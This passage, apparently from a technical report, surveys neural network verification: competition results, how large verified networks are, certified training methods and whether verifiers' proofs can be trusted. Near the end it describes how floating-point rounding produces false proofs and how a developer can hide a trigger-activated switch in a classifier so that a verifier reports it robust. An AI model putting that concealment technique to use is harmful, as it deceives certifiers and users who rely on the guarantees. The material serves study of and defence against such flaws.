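| Layers, heads | DeepT | α,β-CROWN, no splits | Splits on ReLUs only | GenBaB | Images |
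|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| 1, 6 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| 2, 3 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| 2, 6 | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |

Branch and bound proved robustness for most of these images, while single bounds proved it for very few. Nearly all of the improvement came from splitting on the ReLUs that the transformers contain alongside their attention steps. Splitting on products, exponentials and the other nonlinear steps as well proved robustness for only one or two more images per network.

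## How large the verified networks are

By one summary, neural network verification has progressed from networks of about a hundred neurons to networks of about a million, but it is hard to find a source that gives both figures and explains what was counted. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues for AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees. It mentions algorithms that prove properties of neural networks, some perhaps only for restricted classes of networks, but gives no network sizes.

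The lower figure is roughly right for 2017 if it refers to Reluplex, whose test networks had 300 neurons. However, a later version of the paper by Tjeng and colleagues includes a network with 107,496 ReLUs, though training had made most of them stable. A million neurons is about 3,300 times the size of the Reluplex networks, but only about nine times the size of this one.

### Neurons, parameters and inputs

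A network's size can mean its number of neurons or its number of parameters (weights and biases). The number of unstable neurons and the number of inputs that may change often matter more for verification.

An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, or 300 ReLUs in total. The first hidden layer has 5 × 50 weights and 50 biases, or 300 parameters. Each of the other five has 50 × 50 weights and 50 biases, or 2,550 parameters, and the output layer has 255. The total is 13,305 parameters, about 44 per neuron. Comparing the neuron count of a 2017 network with the parameter count of a current one therefore considerably exaggerates how much verified networks have grown.

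The ratio of parameters to ReLUs varies from network to network. In one of the competition's benchmarks, all the networks have seven hidden layers of 250 neurons, so each has 1,750 ReLUs. Those that classify MNIST digits have about 575,000 parameters, while those that classify CIFAR-10 photographs have about 1.1 million. The difference comes entirely from the first layer, where each neuron has one weight per input value, because a photograph has 3,072 input values and a digit has 784.

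A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in the image, so it can have far more neurons than parameters on a large image. VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights, is the largest network in the competition. It takes colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 input values. The table's ReLU and parameter counts for VGG-16 come from the standard architecture.

| Layers | Output of each layer | ReLUs | Parameters |
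|---|---|---|---|
| 2 convolutional | 224 × 224 × 64 | 6,422,528 | 38,720 |
| 2 convolutional | 112 × 112 × 128 | 3,211,264 | 221,440 |
| 3 convolutional | 56 × 56 × 256 | 2,408,448 | 1,475,328 |
| 3 convolutional | 28 × 28 × 512 | 1,204,224 | 5,899,776 |
| 3 convolutional | 14 × 14 × 512 | 301,056 | 7,079,424 |
| 2 fully connected | 4,096 | 8,192 | 119,545,856 |
| Output layer | 1,000 | 0 | 4,097,000 |
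| Total | | 13,555,712 | 138,357,544 |

The first two layers contain 47% of the ReLUs but 0.03% of the parameters. The three fully connected layers, including the output layer, contain 89% of the parameters but fewer than 0.1% of the ReLUs.

The competition's CIFAR-100 benchmark has two residual networks, or ResNets, in which some connections skip layers. According to Ladner and colleagues, the larger one has almost the same structure as ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. The usual version of ResNet-18 for images of 32 × 32 pixels has 65,536 ReLUs after its first layer. Four stages follow, with 262,144, 131,072, 65,536 and 32,768 ReLUs, for a total of 557,056.

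That version has about 11 million parameters, however, and the competition's networks have only 2.5 to 3.8 million, so their layers must be narrower. The number of parameters in a convolutional layer grows with the square of its width, but the number of ReLUs grows only in proportion to the width. If every layer is narrower by the same factor, the larger competition network has roughly 320,000 ReLUs. If its first layer also halves the height and width of the image, the number falls to about 80,000. Either way, the network has well under a million neurons, despite having several million parameters.

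Parameter counts can also include weights that have no effect. One benchmark uses two-level lattice networks, which combine several linear functions by taking minima and maxima. They have two inputs and up to 67 million parameters. Many of these parameters are zero because the benchmark's developer rewrote each network's parallel paths as a single chain of fully connected layers, which more tools could read.

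Some published sizes are doubtful as well. The competition report's overview lists up to 37 million parameters and 1 to 308 varying inputs for YOLO, an object detector. It lists the same upper limit and input range for nn4sys, the benchmark of networks for computer systems. The YOLO network's description gives an input of 52 × 52 pixels in three colours, or 8,112 values, so the overview's figures for YOLO are probably a copying error.

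### How the competition has grown

VNN-COMP began in 2020 and adopted standard file formats for networks and properties the following year. In 2024, eight teams took part, and the organisers divided the benchmarks into a regular track of 12 and an extended track of 8. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, 24 of them in the regular track. The two tracks together contained 553 networks and 3,618 instances.

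Most of this growth is in the number and variety of problems. The VGG-16 benchmark, from 2022, still contains the largest network. The CIFAR-100 benchmark, also from 2022, has shrunk because its developers kept only two of the original four networks, both medium-sized.

Anyone may propose a benchmark, and it enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it. The proposer sets a time limit for each instance, and the rules cap the total at six hours per benchmark. Two benchmarks exceeded this cap in 2026, with totals of 11.5 and 15 hours. Across the regular track, the average limit was 141 seconds, so the results mainly show what a verifier can settle in a few minutes.

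The organisers run all the tools on rented Amazon computers. Each team chooses one of three machines that cost about the same: two have a GPU, and the third has more CPU cores but no GPU. In 2026, 10 of the 13 tools used a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. Tools get no bonus for finishing early.

For each benchmark, the tool with the most points scores 100, and the others score in proportion to their points. The final score is the sum over all benchmarks, so the highest possible total in the regular track was 2,400. This gives the 18 instances of VGG-16 the same weight as the 1,080 instances of safeNLP, the benchmark of small sentence classifiers. Without this scaling, safeNLP would account for almost a third of the result.

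### The 2026 results

α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 2,344.0 points and settled 3,164 of its 3,373 instances. It also received the full 600 points in the extended track, so no tool did better on any of those six benchmarks. The table shows some of the results in the regular track.

| Tool | Score | Instances settled | Share of all instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 93.8% |
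| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 92.1% |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 79.4% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 78.2% |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 59.0% |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 52.7% |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 60.7% |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 46.0% |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 40.9% |

The share of instances a verifier settles is a poor measure of how well it handles large networks, because the safeNLP classifiers, which have only 128 ReLUs each, account for 32% of all instances. Bright, a new verifier from the University of Kent, settled more instances than NNV but scored lower because it took part in 11 benchmarks, while NNV took part in 19.

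Vibecheck came second in its first year. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it over two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. The name refers to "vibe coding", in which a person describes what a program should do and an AI system writes the code. Vibecheck combines bound propagation, tuned slopes, zonotopes and mixed-integer programming with its own GPU branch and bound solver, which its developers call "maybe new".

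An AI agent can therefore help produce a verifier that nearly matches one built over years of research. But most of the techniques were already public, and the people directing the agent knew the field well. Wehbe and Bak also develop nnenum, which came eleventh and runs without a GPU. Bak is also one of the competition's organisers.

The competition is also not a neutral sample of problems, because the teams behind α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proposed or helped propose ten of the 24 regular benchmarks. Developers can tune their tools to each benchmark, a practice that Ladner and colleagues would like to reduce. A user with a different network may see weaker results, especially without expert help choosing settings.

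### From ACAS Xu to VGG-16

Progress is clearest on ACAS Xu, because its networks have not changed since 2017. The benchmark applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 to one network each, for 186 instances in total. In 2026, three tools settled all of them with a limit of 116 seconds per instance, so each tool needed at most about six hours. Reluplex took about ten days to finish 166 cases and left five others open. The two sets of instances differ slightly and the hardware differs a lot, so the speed-up cannot be attributed to better algorithms alone.

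The CIFAR-100 benchmark is a better test of scale. All 3,072 input values may change, and the verifier has 100 seconds per image. The best tool settled 160 of the 200 instances (80.0%). The developers had removed every image that plain CROWN could prove robust, so this figure is not the networks' verified accuracy. They kept some images with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total, to catch false proofs.

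The Tiny ImageNet benchmark is similar, with one ResNet of 3.6 million parameters, 200 images and the same time limit. The original images have 64 × 64 pixels, but the competition report gives 9,408 varying inputs, which matches a colour image of 56 × 56 pixels. Zhou et al. proved 144 of the properties with clipping and learned cuts. Attacks had already found counterexamples to all but about 157, which left about 13 unsolved.

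These ResNets are the best evidence for the upper end of the claim, at least for changes to a whole image. The larger CIFAR-100 network has about 290 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network and, by the estimate above, 270 to 1,100 times as many ReLUs. That is less than the factor of 10,000 between a hundred neurons and a million. The developers had trained the CIFAR-100 networks with CROWN's bounds, which makes them easier to verify than ordinary networks of the same size.

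VGG-16 has more than a million neurons, but some properties in its benchmark allow only a single pixel to change, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. The 18 instances share a time limit of six hours, or 20 minutes each on average.

A change to one pixel leaves most of VGG-16 unaffected. Each neuron in the first layer depends on a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, so one pixel can affect neurons at only nine positions. With 64 neurons at each position, that makes 576 of the layer's 3.2 million ReLUs. In the second layer, the pixel can affect 25 positions, or 1,600 ReLUs. The affected area keeps growing in later layers, but the layers shrink, and over the whole network one pixel can influence at most 418,688 ReLUs, about 3% of the total. The others have fixed values, so a verifier can replace them with constants. Many of the ReLUs that the pixel can influence change so little that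 they are stable too.

When only one input pixel can change, a proof still covers all 13.6 million ReLUs in VGG-16, but the verifier has a much smaller problem to solve. α,β-CROWN's total score in 2026 was only 56 points below the maximum, so it cannot have scored zero on any benchmark and must have settled at least one VGG-16 instance. The total does not show whether it found a proof or a counterexample, or how many pixels could change.

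### Large networks with few inputs

The competition's image generators have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters. Each takes a distance and four random numbers and produces a picture of the road ahead, with another vehicle at that distance. A second network then estimates the distance from the picture. The property to be verified limits all five inputs to small ranges and requires the estimate to stay close to the requested distance.

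A large network with few inputs can be easier to verify than a much smaller image classifier. The competition's vision transformers for CIFAR-10, for example, have fewer than 80,000 parameters, but all 3,072 of their inputs may change. Splitting the input box can work well with five inputs but achieves very little with 3,072.

Having few inputs also limits how many combinations of active and inactive neurons can occur. In a layer that receives n inputs directly, each neuron switches between active and inactive along a flat boundary. A layer of k neurons can therefore divide the input space into at most

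C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, n)

regions, where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of k. With 1,000 neurons and five inputs, this is about 8.3 trillion. That is far too many to check one by one, but it is tiny compared with the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sign patterns, a number with 302 digits, that are possible if the layer has at least 1,000 inputs. Later layers divide these regions further, but the small number of inputs still limits the total.

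Small input ranges also make verification easier, because many neurons then never change sign. With large ranges, even a network with few inputs can be hard to verify. For example, the stability proof for the drone model took 22 hours.

Large networks still take longer to process, even when they have few inputs. Each bound requires a pass through all the layers, and the verifier may need many passes if it splits the input box. The 21 generator instances have an average time limit of about 17 minutes, compared with 20 seconds for safeNLP. Some of the generators also contain vision transformers, which need additional relaxations.

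### What splitting adds

SuperSimple never splits, so its results roughly show how much of the competition requires branch and bound. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, another of the organisers, wrote it as a baseline. It first runs a PGD attack, then computes bounds with CROWN, and then computes them with tuned slopes.

The tool settled 46% of the instances in the regular track on a machine without a GPU, using methods that had existed since 2020. Kaulen also intended it to identify benchmarks that have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between good verifiers.

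On CIFAR-100, SuperSimple proved no properties, while branch and bound proved 127. This is partly because the developers had removed the images that CROWN could prove robust, which left SuperSimple's first bounding step almost no chance of success. Its second step, with tuned slopes, could have succeeded but did not. The lack of a GPU may have contributed, because tuning slopes on a network this large takes many passes and the time limit was 100 seconds.

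The comparison shows that a verifier that splits can often find a proof on images where a single CROWN bound fails. Counterexamples exist for about 18% of the 200 instances, so roughly 164 properties can be true, and the 127 proofs cover more than three quarters of them. The comparison doesn't show that branch and bound is necessary for every image, because SuperSimple would prove some properties if the set included the easy images.

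The newest image benchmark contains 60 instances on networks trained for verifiability. The instances were chosen so that α,β-CROWN takes less than ten seconds on some and more than 1,000 seconds on others. A baseline may therefore solve some instances, while others leave room for improvement.

### Making a network harder without changing it

Relusplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, takes a network and a property and turns stable neurons in the network into unstable ones. The resulting network computes the same function, but the property is harder to verify on it.

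A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation z lies between 1 and 3 for every input in the box. The neuron is stable, and its output is simply z. The same output can be written as

z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z).

For instance, the right-hand side is 2 + 0.5 − 0 when z is 2.5 and 2 + 0 − 0.5 when z is 1.5. The two new pre-activations, z − 2 and 2 − z, both range from −1 to 1, so two unstable neurons have replaced one stable neuron.

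The new form loosens the bounds. At z = 2, both ReLUs return 0, but the triangle relaxation allows each of them to rise to 0.5. The verifier therefore computes a range of 1.5 to 2.5 for the result, although the true value is exactly 2. Because the two pre-activations always have opposite signs, splitting on either neuron removes the error, provided the verifier also uses the split constraint. But if a tool rewrites 20 neurons this way, a verifier that doesn't detect the pairs may have to split on many of them to reach a bound that the original form would have given without any splits.

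The networks in the 2026 benchmark have between 13,000 and 625,000 parameters. The largest is less than a hundredth of the size of the largest image generator. The benchmark contains 120 instances, with both original and rewritten networks. The originals come from four older benchmarks, including ACAS Xu and a set of MNIST classifiers. Li and Nguyen allow three times as long to verify the rewritten networks.

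## Training networks so that they can be verified

Verifiers succeed on image classifiers partly because of how developers train the networks. Certified training includes a computed bound in the loss, which makes the trained network easier to prove robust but less accurate on unmodified images.

### Why ordinary networks resist proof

Ordinary training lowers the loss on the training images without accounting for small perturbations of them. At a radius of 8/255, PGD finds a counterexample for nearly every image that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classifies correctly, so almost none of these images can be verified. At smaller radii, more of the images are robust, but the bounds are often too loose to prove it.

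Suppose every neuron has 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, and pre-activations are typically around 1 in size. If each pixel can change by up to 2/255, a first-layer pre-activation can change by at most 100 × 0.1 × 2/255, or about 0.08. Interval arithmetic multiplies this bound by up to 10 in each further layer, so it can reach 0.8 in the second layer and 8 in the third. Hardly any third-layer neuron then looks stable, even though the actual changes in its inputs largely cancel.

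Training can change the weights to make a network easier to verify. In the two-neuron network, whose margin is 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −1.5. Halving the first layer's weights halves both pre-activation ranges and raises the bound to 0.5, which proves the property without a split. But changes that make verification easier can also make the classifier worse. For example, lowering both biases by 2 would make the bound exact, because both neurons would be inactive throughout the box, but the network would then return 2.5 for every input in the box and could no longer tell these inputs apart.

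### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues describe robust training as a search for weights that minimise the worst-case loss, which is the highest loss in the box around each training image. Finding the exact worst case is as hard as verification, so they estimate it with PGD. Each training step uses PGD to change the images in ways that raise the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images.

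This makes a network much harder to attack, but nothing in the procedure tightens the bounds. In the comparison by Salman and colleagues, linear programs failed to verify robustness on more than half of the images for which such a network may have been robust.

### Training on interval bounds

PGD can only underestimate the worst-case loss. Gowal and colleagues instead trained on an overestimate, which they obtained by computing lower bounds on the margins with interval bound propagation (IBP) and inserting these into the loss function. With two classes and a margin m, the usual loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The two-neuron network then has three different losses:

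- 0.08 for a PGD run that is stuck where the margin is 2.5
- 0.47 for the true worst case, a margin of 0.5
- 1.70 for the interval bound of −1.5

Lowering the last of these also pushes down the limit on the true worst case.

The intervals of an untrained network are so wide that training on them from the start is unstable. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe how Gowal and colleagues dealt with this. They raised the radius from zero over hundreds of epochs, or passes through the training images, and used the loss

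κ · (loss on the original image) + (1 − κ) · (interval loss),

with κ falling from 1 to 0. In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened this phase by starting from smaller random weights and penalising intervals that grow too fast. They also added batch normalisation before each ReLU, which reduces an imbalance between active and inactive neurons.

CROWN-IBP, from 2020, uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN's backward pass only for the output, which avoids most of CROWN's computation. During training, the method can gradually shift from these tighter bounds to plain intervals.

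### Why looser bounds can train better

Tighter bounds give a more accurate estimate of the worst-case loss, but IBP is still at the core of all recent state-of-the-art training methods, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026). *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) attributes this to IBP's "favorable optimization properties", meaning that training can improve interval bounds more easily. Verifiers that use branch and bound tend to use tighter methods, because the network's weights no longer change during verification.

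One possible difficulty is that CROWN's choice of slope can change abruptly. If a pre-activation lies between −1 and 0.99, CROWN uses a slope of 0, and its lower bound on the ReLU's output is 0. If the upper limit rises to 1.01, the slope switches to 1 and the lower bound drops to −1, while the interval bound stays at 0. A tiny change in the weights can thus cause a large jump in the loss that the gradient does not reflect.

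Loose intervals also matter less during training than in a finished network, because training can adjust the weights until the intervals are reasonably tight. Halving the weights in the two-neuron network had the same effect.

However, the advantage of looser bounds depends on the radius. At 2/255, after careful tuning, Kaulen and colleagues obtained clearly better CIFAR-10 networks with CROWN-IBP than with IBP. The best settings kept a substantial share of CROWN-IBP's tighter bounds until the end of training. At 8/255, the two methods produced similar results, and the best settings used plain interval bounds almost entirely by the end of training.

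### Mixing interval bounds with attacks

Interval training penalises a network for outputs that no real input can produce, which lowers its accuracy. Two later methods reduce this penalty by combining interval bounds with PGD.

SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, computes intervals for only a small part of the box. It uses PGD to search for an adversarial example and places a smaller box around the point it finds, with a radius τ times the original. For the two-neuron network with τ = 0.25, the small box could be centred at (0.75, 0). Both pre-activations then lie between 0.25 and 1.25, so both neurons are stable, and the interval bound on the margin rises from −1.5 to 0. This bound isn't guaranteed to hold for the whole box, but training doesn't need that guarantee because a verifier checks the finished network.

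MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues introduced in 2024, computes both losses and takes a weighted sum:

L = α · L_IBP + (1 − α) · L_adv.

L_IBP is the interval loss over the whole box, and L_adv is the loss at the input that PGD found. The weight α is between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the slopes in α-CROWN. The method is adversarial training when α = 0 and interval training when α = 1. Raising α generally makes the network easier to verify but less accurate on unmodified images.

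The true worst-case loss lies between L_adv and L_IBP, so for any given image some value of α makes the sum equal to it. In the two-neuron example, with losses of 0.08 and 1.70, that value is about 0.24. The right value differs between images and changes during training, so developers choose α by testing how well the resulting networks perform.

Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with all four methods, using published settings. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. The last column gives an upper limit on verified accuracy.

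| Training | Standard accuracy | Proved without splits | PGD finds no counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.35% | 53.21% | 57.50% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.26% | 53.97% | 57.82% |
| SABR | 79.66% | 46.29% | 64.06% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.04% | 50.09% | 68.76% |

Without splits, SABR and MTL-IBP look worse than the older methods because their networks have looser bounds, but branch and bound reverses the order. Branch and bound raised the verified accuracy of De Palma and colleagues' original MTL-IBP network from 51.35% to 63.24%, above the upper limit for either older method in the table. The mixed losses thus produce more accurate and more robust networks by leaving more of the work to the verifier. In a later experiment, complete verification took an average of 7 seconds per image for networks trained with IBP and 47 seconds for those trained with MTL-IBP.

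Another approach is to build the guarantee into the architecture. In a 1-Lipschitz network, no score can change by more than the largest change to any input value. Changing each input value by at most ε can then lower a margin by at most 2ε, so any margin above 2ε proves robustness without bound propagation. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* describes SortNet as the best-performing network of this kind.

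### The cost in accuracy

For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen proposed a benchmark called Challenging Certified Training, based on six networks he trained with MTL-IBP. CNN-7 is a convolutional network with seven layers of weights, and the wide version has more filters per layer. The table, from Ladner and colleagues, shows the results of running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds each.

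| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Verified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

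An ordinary ResNet-18 classifies about 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and, without pretraining on other data, roughly 60% of those in Tiny ImageNet. CNN-7 is less accurate partly because of its architecture, but mostly because it is trained to be robust. When trained for perturbations of up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, it misclassifies 43% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, compared with about 5% for the ordinary network.

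There has still been progress. At 8/255, both accuracies are well above those of the large CIFAR-10 network that Tjeng and colleagues verified.

### Verification as a bottleneck

Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out, which makes it impossible to tell which of the two networks for 2/255 is more robust. If every unresolved image is robust, the wide network's true figure is 74.61% and the standard network's is 72.62%. If none is, the wide network is almost six points behind the standard one. Determining whether widening the network helped would require a better verifier.

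At 8/255, a better verifier could raise CNN-7's verified accuracy only slightly, to 36.83% if all the unresolved images were robust. CNN-7 also correctly classifies another 20% or so of the test images for which α,β-CROWN found counterexamples, so only better training can raise verified accuracy much further.

Kaulen selected ten instances per network for the competition based on how long α,β-CROWN had taken on them in its standard configuration. Of the 60 instances, 12 had taken up to 10 seconds, 12 had taken 10 to 100 seconds, 18 had taken 100 to 1,000 seconds, and 18 had timed out. The time limits in the competition averaged six minutes.

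| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Settled, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 38 |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 33 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 11 |

The best tool settled 63% of the instances. This understates how well it handles such networks in general, because timeouts made up 30% of the sample but only 5% of the original runs. As on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, SuperSimple found only counterexamples.

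### How researchers compare training methods

Each training method has settings that trade standard accuracy against verified accuracy, so comparing a single pair of figures from each method reveals little about which is better. Kaulen and colleagues criticise earlier papers for making such comparisons and recommend comparing Pareto fronts instead. A network is on a method's Pareto front if no other network the method produced is better on one measure and at least as good on the other.

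They ran an automated search over all the settings together, with 300 trials for each method and dataset. The search was guided by quick bounds, and α,β-CROWN then verified a selection of the best networks. The table shows the standard accuracy, followed by the verified accuracy, of one network from each front.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
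| IBP | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% / 60.94% | 52.47% / 34.41% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| SABR | 80.15% / 64.44% | 56.06% / 34.26% | 42.10% / 27.42% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

Some methods performed much better than their published results. CTBench, a systematic comparison from 2025, had reported standard and verified accuracies of 67.60% and 57.11% for CROWN-IBP at 2/255, and 30.58% and 20.96% for SABR on Tiny ImageNet. Poor tuning of older methods had made newer ones look like larger advances than they were. At the two smaller radii, SABR and MTL-IBP remain clearly ahead. SABR is generally better on standard accuracy and MTL-IBP on verified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress has stalled.

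Tuning may not explain all of the improvement. Kaulen and colleagues varied only α for MTL-IBP, kept De Palma and colleagues' other settings, and obtained a front competitive with the one from their full search. At 2/255, the full search could still do better.

They also object to the common practice of choosing settings by their results on the test images, which makes the reported accuracy too optimistic. They did the same so that their results could be compared with earlier ones. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning, the test results were worse in almost every case. Some of this drop may have come from training on fewer images.

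Verification took much of the study's computing time. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the search took 237 hours and the final verification took 1,311. Reducing the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image cut verification to 208 hours and left nearly the same networks on the front, though with somewhat lower verified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues therefore recommend developing training methods whose networks can be verified quickly, rather than raising verified accuracy by extending the time limit.

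## Whether a verifier's answer can be trusted

A counterexample is easy to check, but most verifiers report that a property holds without giving any evidence that can be checked. That answer can be wrong for three reasons. The verifier may contain a bug. It may round numbers in a way that makes a negative bound positive. Or it may prove the property for a network that differs slightly from the one in use, for example because the deployed software adds the same numbers in a different order.

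### How rounding can break a proof

Networks and most verifiers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits. The 64-bit format has 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. The computer rounds after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. For example, 2⁵⁴ + 1 rounds to 2⁵⁴ in this format, so computing 2⁵⁴ + 1 − 2⁵⁴ from left to right gives 0, while 2⁵⁴ − 2⁵⁴ + 1 gives 1.

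Rounding errors in ordinary networks are tiny, but they can still decide the outcome if the margin is close to zero. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for such cases with MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier by Tjeng and colleagues. Their search had three steps:

1. Darken an image until MIPVerify can only just prove robustness. A further change in brightness of less than one part in ten million makes the proof fail.
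2. Use MIPVerify to find an input in the box where the margin is almost as small as possible.
3. Change the pixels of this input at random by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷, keep the changes that lower the margin, and repeat until the network misclassifies the image.

They tried this on 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images, with five ways of computing the convolutional layers in PyTorch, a standard software library. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a counterexample to a property that MIPVerify had reported as proved. All five implementations were affected. Winograd, a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors, failed most often, in 32 of 64 cases.

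The images were chosen to lie at the edge of what MIPVerify could prove, so these figures don't mean that a quarter of ordinary proofs are wrong. The search succeeded every time the margin in step 2 was below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷, and the largest margin at which it succeeded was 3.2 × 10⁻⁴.

Loose bounds offer some protection against false proofs. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones. But Jia and Rinard also built a network for which CROWN gave a false proof. CROWN merges the weights of neurons that are always active into the next layer, so it rounds differently from a program that runs the layers one by one. In this network, a difference of 10⁻⁷ between the scores decided the class.

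### Networks designed to mislead a verifier

Rounding can also hide large errors if someone designs the network for that purpose. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) used a neuron with two inputs, weighted ω and −ω, and a bias of 1. When both inputs are 1, its correct value is ω − ω + 1 = 1, which the deployed network gets by adding the bias last. If ω is large enough, a solver that adds the numbers in another order can lose the 1 to rounding, get 0 and conclude that the neuron is never active.

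They generated 8,500 versions of a small network around this neuron, with ω between 2⁵⁴ and 2⁷⁰, and ran MIPVerify with three different solvers. Every network had a counterexample, but MIPVerify reported each time that none existed.

They then added the neuron to an MNIST classifier as a hidden switch. If the top left pixel, which is black in every MNIST image, is brighter than 0.05, the network replaces the predicted digit with the next one. At a radius of 0.1, an attacker can flip the switch on any image, so the error rate under attack is 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the original classifier.

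Weights as large as 10¹⁷ are easy to notice, but Zombori and colleagues spread them over 20 or 50 extra layers. With ω = 2⁵⁴, the weights in these layers are around 6.5 or 2.1. These versions still misled MIPVerify with all three solvers in 92% to 99% of cases, and in every case when ω was larger. This attack requires a dishonest developer, so it matters most when a company submits its own network for certification.

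Their defence is to change every weight at random by up to a billionth of its value. This left the classifier's accuracy at 98.11%. The two large weights no longer cancelled, and the remainder was far larger in magnitude than the bias of 1. In about half of the cases, the remainder is negative and the switch stays off permanently. In the rest, the verifier can detect the switch. In one such test, MIPVerify found counterexamples for 98.3% of the images. The defence works against this attack, but they expect that other attacks are possible.

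### Rounding outward

A verifier can make its own arithmetic safe by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to bound the margin 1 − 3 × (1/3), which is exactly 0. With ordinary rounding, 1/3 becomes 0.333, the product is 0.999, and the margin comes out as 0.001, which wrongly seems to prove that the margin is positive. With outward rounding, the computer rounds the subtracted part up, so 1/3 becomes 0.334, the product of 1.002 becomes 1.01, and the lower bound is −0.01, which is looser but sound.

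The network rounds when it runs, just as the verifier does, so the verifier also has to widen each neuron's range by the largest error the deployed software could make there. According to Jia and Rinard, DeepPoly and a related method do this for software that computes each weighted sum directly. Using an algorithm such as Winograd, or a chip that uses fewer digits, would invalidate the guarantee or require a new analysis. Zombori and colleagues add that parallel hardware can group the terms of a sum in exponentially many ways, and the bound has to hold for all of them.

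Outward rounding therefore loosens the bounds somewhat and ties the proof to particular software. A verifier that uses it may also never settle a property whose true margin is smaller than the possible rounding error. Outward rounding can be hard to combine with the GPU methods that made verifiers fast. In 2025, PyRAT's developers claimed floating-point soundness in general and ran the tool on a machine without a GPU. In 2026, they ran it on a machine with a GPU, and in their description in Ladner and colleagues' report they limited the claim to CPUs.

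Jia and Rinard warn against simpler fixes, such as verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999. That margin may be too small, and a dishonest developer can scale the scores to make rounding errors larger. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would avoid its rounding errors, but it would probably be slow, and the proof would only apply to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic.

Another solution is to restrict the network to coarse values. If all weights and activations are multiples of fixed step sizes, every exact sum is a multiple of the product of those steps. If the rounding error is less than half this product, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result. Binarized networks, whose weights and activations are only ±1, are the extreme case. The competition's traffic sign benchmark includes one network with only binary parameters, which recognises 81.54%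 of German signs. Two networks with some real-valued parameters reach over 95%, but they also take larger images as input.

Bounds that are sound for a network in exact arithmetic may not hold for its deployed version. An attacker can design a network that behaves correctly in full precision and on most machines but swaps its two classes in one particular environment.

### Tests with known answers

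Developers usually look for bugs by comparing verifiers. If one reports a proof and another finds a counterexample, the first must be wrong. This method misses false proofs on hard instances where no tool finds a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported a proof for every instance of the vision transformer benchmark. No other tool found a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound.

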